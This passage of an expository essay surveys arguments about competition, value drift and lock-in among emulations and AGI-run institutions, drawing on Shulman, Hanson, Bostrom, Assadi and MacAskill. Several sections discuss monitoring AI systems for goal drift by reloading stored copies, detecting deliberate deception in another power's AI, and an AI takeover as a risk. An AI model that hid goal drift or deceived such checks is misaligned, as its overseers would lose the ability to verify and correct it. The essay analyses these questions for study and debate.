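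The clan can secure loyalty in the same way. Shulman suggests testing a saved mind exhaustively, by putting it in staged situations and inspecting its software, then copying it as often as needed. Each copy's experiences might still change its values, so the copies agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies of the same saved mind, before drift can build up. In the worked example's terms, ε is close to zero and k may be negative, since the attitude that keeps values fixed also raises output. If loyalty raised output by 5% and vetting used up 1% of output, the clan would produce about 4% more per generation than a rival with neither.

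Shulman gives several reasons why an emulation might agree to this. Some philosophers hold that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which a copy preserves. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of the philosophers at selected departments accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives the destruction of their body if a functionally identical one appears elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman notes that the survey did not ask about dying for a copy that already exists alongside you. Another reason is that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her projects. Whoever chose the minds to copy could also look for people who felt this way.

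When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage in productivity would let a loyal clan outbid emulations that valued their own survival. The clan would also make more money from its discoveries, because it could limit its own numbers without help from the courts and spend the profits on more experiments. An emulation that improved itself and then copied itself without restraint would drive wages down and gain little.

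Shulman thinks the advantage could extend to war. He imagines a surprise attack that destroys an enemy completely but leads to retaliation that kills 90% of the attackers. That would be a disaster for people who care about their own survival, but a superorganism could replace its dead in about 3.3 doublings, or less than a month if its hardware doubled every week.

Hanson doubts that much of this would happen. He argues that winning species and organisations often enforce shared values on a small scale but far less on a large one, and that most of the gains Shulman describes could come from property rights, contracts and trade. For example, an emulation might agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay its way. Accepting such a deal takes much less devotion than belonging to a superorganism. He also thinks that minds already evolved to fit into loyal teams,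 so making them more loyal would probably reduce some other quality, such as mental agility.

His objection about innovation is the most relevant to how much output a clan must give up to keep its copies' values unchanged. Copies that adapt to different tasks may learn things that nobody can merge back into a single mind, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. If the million workers above belonged to a thousand trades with a thousand copies in each, vetting one specialist for every trade would take 10% of their output instead of 0.01%. A clan could avoid most of this vetting by using one vetted mind for everything, but it would then lose the advantages of specialising.

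Hanson concedes that copies of one intensely trained emulation would dominate a range of tasks and would agree on values somewhat more easily. That is far less than Shulman needs to show that superorganisms would take over the world, but it is enough for vetting to take little effort wherever many copies do the same job.

One commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that shared values are not enough to make copies into a superorganism. If every copy cared most about its own survival, the copies would conflict despite having identical values. A superorganism needs members who all put the group first, so this kind of competition would reward stability only in some values.

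Shulman writes that clans of loyal copies could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent and appalling totalitarianism, and he does not claim that the surviving values would be good. He also expects competition to make it harder to keep values unchanged. If some alteration made emulations more productive but carried a risk of insanity or changed values, clans might have to adopt it or fall below subsistence. A saved state protects a clan from drift between upgrades, but each upgrade brings the risk back. He suggests that people might do best to shape the character of the first emulations through careful selection and testing.

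### Values that last for billions of years

In *AGI and lock in*, Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution run by AGI systems could avoid value drift even if its members kept learning. They think it could pursue its values until something external stopped it, such as foreign intervention, and that the world's main economic and military powers could together create an institution able to defend itself. In the discussion, one author accepted that competition among several powers could prevent this in practice. The paper argues that such stability is possible, and mostly does not argue that it is likely or desirable.

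A commenter there described how an institution could keep its stated values intact and still act against them. Suppose a civilisation is committed to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument for a new arrangement of matter that seems to produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument contains a mistake that exploits a weakness in how everyone in that civilisation reasons, and the new arrangement produces something else. The file containing the goal is unchanged, so error-correcting codes would detect nothing. Committing to one specific design instead would only lock in any flaws that design already had.

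Someone, apparently an author, replied that such a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have many people and AI systems review each argument. It could also forbid the reasoning, so that most systems would do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything resembling ethics or philosophy. The writer said this seemed a bad idea. The commenter doubted that anyone could separate philosophy from technology cleanly, because people often have to answer philosophical questions before they can use a new technology safely.

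The philosopher William MacAskill has since made a broader case that values could last. His 2025 Forethought paper *Persistent Path-Dependence* answers the objection that the effects of present choices will eventually fade. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, another 2025 Forethought piece, describes how people might transmit their values perfectly to each new generation, or modify their own minds so that they could never change their views. A zealot, for example, might choose unshakeable certainty that their religion is true. That would remove the need for many checks. The zealot would be at little disadvantage where the belief made no difference to earning, fighting or travelling, but at a serious disadvantage where it was false and rivals could exploit it.

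In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go*, a discussion of MacAskill's paper, a reader objected that a culture spread over many star systems could not stay in contact often enough to keep its parts from changing in different directions. Two colonies ten light-years apart would wait at least 20 years for a reply, which would feel like 20,000 years to emulations running a thousand times faster than people. This delay is a serious problem for colonies that learn and redesign themselves, but it hardly matters for colonies that run exact copies of one fixed design, because each can correct errors in its own copy without contacting the others.

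Hanson replied to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias. He doubted that one power would take over, and said that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. A civilisation that had kept its values by giving up new ideas might then meet rivals that had kept improving.

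The commenter who described the mistaken argument about pleasure also thought feasibility was the wrong question. If the only workable way to keep values fixed lost 99% of what the universe could have been worth, that loss would matter more than the fact that it worked. Neither the discussion nor the later replies estimate how much would be lost by keeping values fixed in minds that continue to learn. The estimates of 25 copies and a trillionth of a probe's speed both concern minds or instructions that stay the same.

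## What coordination and defence would have to achieve

An agent can keep its values intact for a million years by checking its successors and still end up with almost none of the world's resources, because the checks do nothing to slow rivals that skip them. To do better, it would have to change the rules of the competition or get out of its rivals' reach. Bostrom thinks only a single power without equals could change the rules permanently. Assadi adds two other possibilities: agreements among separate powers, and defences so strong that nobody has to care what their neighbours are doing.

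### Taxing the faster growers

If competition by default favours minds that give up whatever does not help them compete, Bostrom sees only two remedies. A society could prevent such minds from arising, or it could change the rewards so that they no longer outgrow everybody else. He rejects prevention as a general solution, because people who would happily give up leisure to multiply already exist, and learning and self-enhancement would keep producing more. Prevention might still help where the harm is clear and the remedy is ethical and takes few resources. His example is a law against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

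Bostrom thinks it is misleading to say that a policy of changing the rewards would help "the weak and unfit", because laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already help determine who prospers, and so who counts as fit.

He assumes that outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs, so banning the outsourcing of mental work would be crude. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that still lead worthwhile lives. Firms would then outsource only the tasks where it brings the greatest returns, and the government could set the tax high enough for the subsidised minds to thrive. The government would not have to protect these minds in every line of work, since many agents with other values would be harmless or useful to them.

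A simple calculation shows how high the tax would have to be. Suppose value-keepers hold a share s of a country's wealth, and each unit of it earns a fraction c less than a unit held by indifferent agents. The government taxes the earnings of indifferent agents at a rate τ and gives the proceeds to the value-keepers. Both groups grow equally fast when

1 − τ = (1 − c) + τ(1 − s)/s

which simplifies to

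τ = c·s

If value-keepers hold a tenth of the wealth and their growth penalty is 10%, a tax of 1% is enough. But the whole country then grows 1% more slowly than a rival country made up entirely of indifferent agents. The table shows the effect after the rival has doubled 100 times, which is about as much growth as two powers would have room for if each started with as much matter as the Earth.

| Growth penalty of value-keepers | Their share of the country's wealth | Tax needed | Country's final size compared with an equal rival that protects nobody |
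|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 3 parts in 100 million |

### Why Bostrom wants a single power

Bostrom thinks that no local power could control evolution, because the country shrinks relative to others. Its policy stops selection among its own inhabitants, but selection still operates among countries, and in the long run the protective ones become marginal or drop the policy. The table suggests that a country could protect a small group at a small penalty throughout the period of growth without losing much. But in a full world where countries kept replacing one another, even a small disadvantage would eventually be fatal.

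Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) adds that this power must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. It could favour worthwhile lives over output because no competitor could overtake it.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few basic rules and otherwise stayed out of sight. It could also arise without any government, if all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values.

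A self-enforcing moral code could also coordinate agents. Bostrom imagines a code that tells its followers to give one another preferential treatment, so that once enough agents follow it, the rest join out of self-interest. Suppose that following the code reduces an agent's growth by 2%, and that preferential treatment would add 10% if everybody else followed it. If the benefit rises in proportion to the number of followers, joining increases an agent's growth once they make up more than a fifth of the population. Below that level, the code would tend to die out. Agents that don't care about the code itself would join too, but only if followers could detect and punish cheats.

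A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach. Several singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

### Permanent alliances

Bostrom considers one way value-keepers might survive a general war for resources after property rights break down, even if no one had set up a singleton beforehand. The agents in such a war could negotiate, unlike plants and animals, among which the less efficient of two kinds competing for the same niche usually dies out. Bostrom sees no reason to expect value-keepers to fight on one side and indifferent agents on the other, and coalitions would probably include both.

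Human alliances shift, but more advanced minds might be able to prove that they had permanently committed themselves to a coalition, perhaps by letting others scan them. Coalitions would then bargain for the support of uncommitted agents, and some value-keepers would get good terms from the coalition that eventually won. Those terms would last because no member of the coalition could switch sides.

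The timing of the bargain matters more than how efficient the value-keepers are. An ally who produces 10% less than an indifferent agent still adds 90% as much strength, and a coalition that might lose has good reason to offer concessions for that strength. Once it had won, it would have no reason to offer any. Value-keepers who had backed the losers, or nobody, would depend on the winners' goodwill.

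Bostrom thinks the winning alliance would in effect be a singleton. It would have to stop its own members from evolving in ways that overturned the agreement, presumably through taxes, subsidies and bans on the most dangerous types. The war would also waste resources and lives, and it might kill everyone. He would prefer to create the singleton directly.

### Three conditions and a lower bound

Assadi thinks that a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage could each, in principle, prevent a future that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is an example of what can happen without them. Nobody could have governed the Stone Age world or negotiated a treaty for it, so farmers took over almost everywhere, although Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen this. He thinks some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese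 in the Indian Ocean, escaped because distance gave them a defensive advantage until ships improved.

A world government could grow out of existing institutions if they acquired the power to use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help from a country it believes is building nuclear weapons, but cannot compel it to stop. A single country could also conquer the world after a burst of growth. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world's output to about 15%, and a similar leap might take a country from 15% to 95%. Nuclear weapons complicate such forecasts because they give North Korea far more political influence than its small economy otherwise would. A world government would also have to last. Assadi points out that even a million years is a tiny fraction of the time the Earth has left to support life.

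He cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's account of fishers in Alanya, Turkey, as an example of coordination without a government. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences, divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day so that everyone took a turn at the best ones. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves. The fishers could see who was in the wrong place, which would be much harder for colonies several light-years apart.

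If a strong world government, strong coordination and a strong defensive advantage are all absent, Assadi's flowchart leads to a future that nobody chose. Anyone who accepts that step can calculate a lower bound:

P(unchosen future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

With made-up probabilities of 0.5 at each step, the bound is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Assadi lowers it to account for the chance that humanity first goes extinct or loses power to uncontrolled AI systems. If that chance were 20%, also a made-up figure, the bound would be 10%. The true probability could be higher, because a world government might exist and still not restrain competition.

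Assadi does not defend any particular figures, but he concludes that people need a specific set of highly confident beliefs to dismiss the possibility. Three moderately confident guesses are enough, however. Someone who thinks each condition is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones are absent, gets an upper bound of only 0.8%. Those guesses may be hard to justify together, because whatever prevented a world government might also prevent strong agreements. If the probabilities of absence were 20%, 60% and 60%, the bound would be about 7%.

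The 12.5% figure also assumes that competition would inevitably produce an unchosen future if all three conditions failed. Shulman's probes are one reason to doubt this, since they would carry their makers' values with almost no loss of speed. If the chance of an unchosen future in that case were only even, the figure would fall to about 6%.

### Agreements that powers can trust

Separate powers can often gain from an agreement because fighting uses up resources on both sides. Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100 units. A would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would use up 10 units of each side's resources. A can then expect 50 units from a war and B can expect 30, so both would do better with any split that gives A between 50 and 70.

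They may still fail to agree, for two reasons that Assadi takes from the political scientist James Fearon. One is private information. If A and B disagree about who would win, there may be no split that both prefer to war, and revealing their strength could weaken them. The United States, for example, might struggle to prove it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without helping an enemy prevent that retaliation.

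The other obstacle to agreement is that neither side can guarantee it will keep to the terms later. Suppose B accepts 40 units and gives A the other 60, but the new territory gives A an 80% chance of winning a later war. B could then expect only 10 from fighting, and A could demand nearly everything. If B foresees this, it should fight at once, even though both sides know of a better division. Agreements between value-keepers and faster-growing rivals have the same problem, because the rivals' bargaining position improves every year.

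Assadi mentions that countries could place large sums in escrow and lose them if they broke a treaty, or jointly build robots to enforce it. But each country would need to know that the other had not tampered with the robots. A 2015 programming contest shows how hard that could be. Entrants had to write inspection software for a nuclear disarmament treaty, with a hidden way to cheat that expert reviewers would not notice. The winner's program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a genuine warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling fakes.

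Some futurists expect advanced AI systems to solve the problem by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this, because a scaled-up version of today's systems may find its own code no easier to understand or alter than we find our brains. He also considers whether preferences might converge, leaving less to bargain about. Richer people might care less about taking a neighbour's wealth, and better evidence might settle disputes that only look like differences in values. The wealth argument assumes that people still get less satisfaction from each additional unit of wealth, which would not be true of an agent that only wanted to expand.

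### The last chance to enforce rules in space

Any of these arrangements would have to be in place before colonists left for the stars in large numbers. Hanson thinks the crucial period begins when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. A colony that broke the rules early on would be vulnerable, because people near Earth would still be growing richer and improving their technology, and could later overrun it. Reprisals would become harder as growth and innovation slowed.

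The arithmetic of a chase shows why. If a pursuer leaves t years after a runaway ship and flies at v₂ against the runaway's v₁, then, leaving aside any stops, it catches up after

v₁·t / (v₂ − v₁)

years. A pursuer that leaves 100 years late at 0.99c catches a ship flying at 0.9c after 1,000 years. At 0.91c it needs 9,000 years, and at 0.9c it never catches up. Once everybody has the best possible ships, a head start is permanent. Weapons fired over long distances would not help much, since Hanson expects their targets to evade them by moving unpredictably.

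He therefore thinks that central coordination of the frontier becomes impossible once enough colonists with varied enough personalities are moving away fast enough. One obedient fleet would do no harm, and a few rebels might turn back or die on the way. But once a mixture of colonists was out of reach, no one could stop the race for unclaimed stars.

Sandberg reaches a similar conclusion, though his calculations suggest that a race need not waste much. Coordination can't be enforced over large distances, so he warns that major waste could follow if colonists had no ground rules, or bad ones, when they lost contact. Hanson's deadline comes much earlier. Radio messages could reach colonies for billions of years after it became impossible to punish them, so colonists might hear new rules but would obey them only if they wanted to.

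Bostrom suggests that a singleton could give every colonist a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. One law would require colonists to give their descendants the same desire. Another would require them to check each new generation more strictly as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. The singleton could postpone colonisation until it had mastered these methods.

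Coordination would have to be extremely reliable. If a fleet settled 10 billion stars and each colony had a one in a trillion chance of defecting, there would be about a 1% chance of at least one defection. Loyal neighbours might stop a rebel colony from spreading if it were deep inside settled space, but not if it were at the frontier. Waiting would be much less risky for a singleton than for one of several competing powers, because nobody on Earth could use the delay to get ahead of it, though aliens still could. Assadi notes that the whole problem returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet.

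### Holding stars without an agreement

Defence might make much of this coordination unnecessary. Hanson and Sandberg both assume that a settled star would cost too much to conquer, and Sandberg's reason is that its defenders could destroy its resources first. Let V be the value of a star, a the cost of attacking it, and d the fraction of its resources that the defenders could destroy. An attack pays only if

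(1 − d)·V > a

If the defenders could destroy 99% of the resources, an attack would have to cost less than 1% of what the star was worth.

If defence is this easy, Bostrom's argument against local powers is much weaker in settled space. A group that taxed its most productive members to protect worthwhile lives would still fall behind its rivals, but the rivals could not use their greater wealth to take its stars. The group would have to prevent indifference from spreading among its own members, which it could do without anyone else's consent by acting as a kind of singleton within its own borders.

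Easy defence could help a group keep what it has, but it would not help the group win new stars. A group that stayed in the solar system while others raced outwards would have one of the galaxy's 100 billion or more stars. That share is tiny, but the Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity now uses. Someone who mainly wants a good way of life to survive could be content with this, while someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible would regard it as almost total defeat.

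Strong defence would also make the race more important. In a summary of his argument in *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go*, MacAskill says that if star systems are strongly defence-dominant, their first owners could in principle hold them indefinitely. Later trades and gifts would depend heavily on who started with what. A power that expected this would have a strong reason to claim as much as possible before others did.

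The threat to destroy a star deters an invader only if the invader believes it. Defenders who thought the star would still support some good lives under its conqueror might hesitate to destroy it, much as the tolerant player surrenders in Wei Dai's game with the button. Hanson also allows that destroying a star's settlement with long-distance weapons, without capturing anything, might take few resources. An attacker who only wanted resources would gain nothing by using such a weapon but could gain a great deal by threatening to use it.

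Assadi is unsure whether the most advanced technology will favour defence or attack. The expansion of the universe might eventually prevent attacks between groups of galaxies by cutting them off from one another. Until then, he adds, people might have to give up consumption to stay competitive, and they might not be willing to.

### The dangers of a world government

A singleton with bad values would be worse than any bad government in history. Bostrom points out that today other states can overtake or invade a failing one, its people can emigrate, and its reformers can point to better examples abroad. He thinks none of these protections would work in a bad singleton, though a good one might deliberately preserve a variety of societies within it. He still thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. In *The Future of Human Evolution* he treats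 which policies to promote now as a separate question, because creating a singleton might increase the risk of a permanent global oppressive regime.

In an essay that Assadi quotes, Caplan argues that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable. With no freer neighbours to keep up with, it would not need to borrow new ideas, and it could protect itself by avoiding all change.

Hanson worries that a world government would decay. As Assadi summarises his case, organisms, physical objects, legal systems, software and firms all seem to rot with age, and competition normally replaces the decayed ones. Without competitors, a world government might perform worse and worse, but it would not necessarily fall, since nobody else would be there to take over. Hanson's and Caplan's concerns could therefore both prove right, and the government would work badly and last a very long time.

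A singleton could reduce the problem by letting firms, cities or regions compete and replacing those that failed. Bostrom expects that a singleton could allow novelty and step in later if something became dangerous. But Hanson's objection would still apply to those in charge of choosing replacements, since no outsider could remove them.

Assadi also suspects that it may be impossible to do much about competition. He measures how tractable the problem is by how much the probability of an evolutionary catastrophe would drop if people made the best reasonable effort instead of none. The more someone believes that competition, rather than deliberate choice, shapes history, the smaller they should expect that drop to be. In the made-up example, raising the chance of strong coordination from 50% to 55% would lower the bound from 12.5% to 11.25%. If the bound were exact, the effort would be worthwhile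 only if it added less than about 1.25 percentage points to the risk of something equally bad, such as a permanent tyranny. Assadi suggests that promoting coordination among separate powers may be more promising than promoting a world government.

### Whether the first rules would last

An agreement reached while one was still possible would help only if it lasted. MacAskill argues in the Forethought paper on path-dependence that it could. He says values have changed constantly throughout history partly because people die, cannot choose their successors' values, and cannot build institutions that represent them faithfully after death. New technology could remove all of these limits.

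MacAskill's main example is a constitution that AGI systems would enforce. A dominant power would train one to understand the constitution and want to uphold it, then build police and military machines that obeyed it. The power would store copies of the original system in several places and periodically reload them to check whether systems that had kept learning still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the United States Constitution means instead of relying on later judges.

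Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, if each could verify that the other's police and military systems were loyal to it. This would let each country bind its future self without a world government. Verification would require people to understand an AI system's goals from its internal workings well enough to detect deliberate deception, which the disarmament contest suggests would be difficult.

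MacAskill thinks that if one group became dominant, or if defences were strong enough to maintain a permanent balance of power, outsiders could be kept from disrupting such a system. He expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. A reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go* objected that designing new beings and modifying oneself would make values less stable. Both could be right, because people could use the same tools to lock values in or to change them quickly. A treaty would have to settle which uses to allow.

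If the first rules did last, their content would matter a great deal. MacAskill points out that a dictator who could design the population would not need to spy on it, because its members would sincerely support the regime. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, discusses whether people would choose good rules. One obstacle it lists is that evolutionary forces might determine the future even if nearly everyone had the same moral view. MacAskill and Moorhouse think patient, altruistic people might gain influence over time by saving more and having more children, but they would not have time to do so if the most important decisions came early and then persisted.

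Powers with different values could both benefit from sharing the universe. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine one group turning the Milky Way into a pleasant, conventional utopia while another, which wants as much happiness as possible, takes all the other galaxies within reach. Each would get nearly everything it wanted. This depends on one group being satisfied with a single galaxy. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much smaller gains from trade when both sides value each additional star as much as the last and want to use it in incompatible ways. An agent that only wants to expand fits this description, although it could still gain from an agreement not to waste resources on a race.

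Threats could undo these bargains. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people with the right values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of what they have to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure whether all the parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented extortion, or whether it would remain stable if they did.
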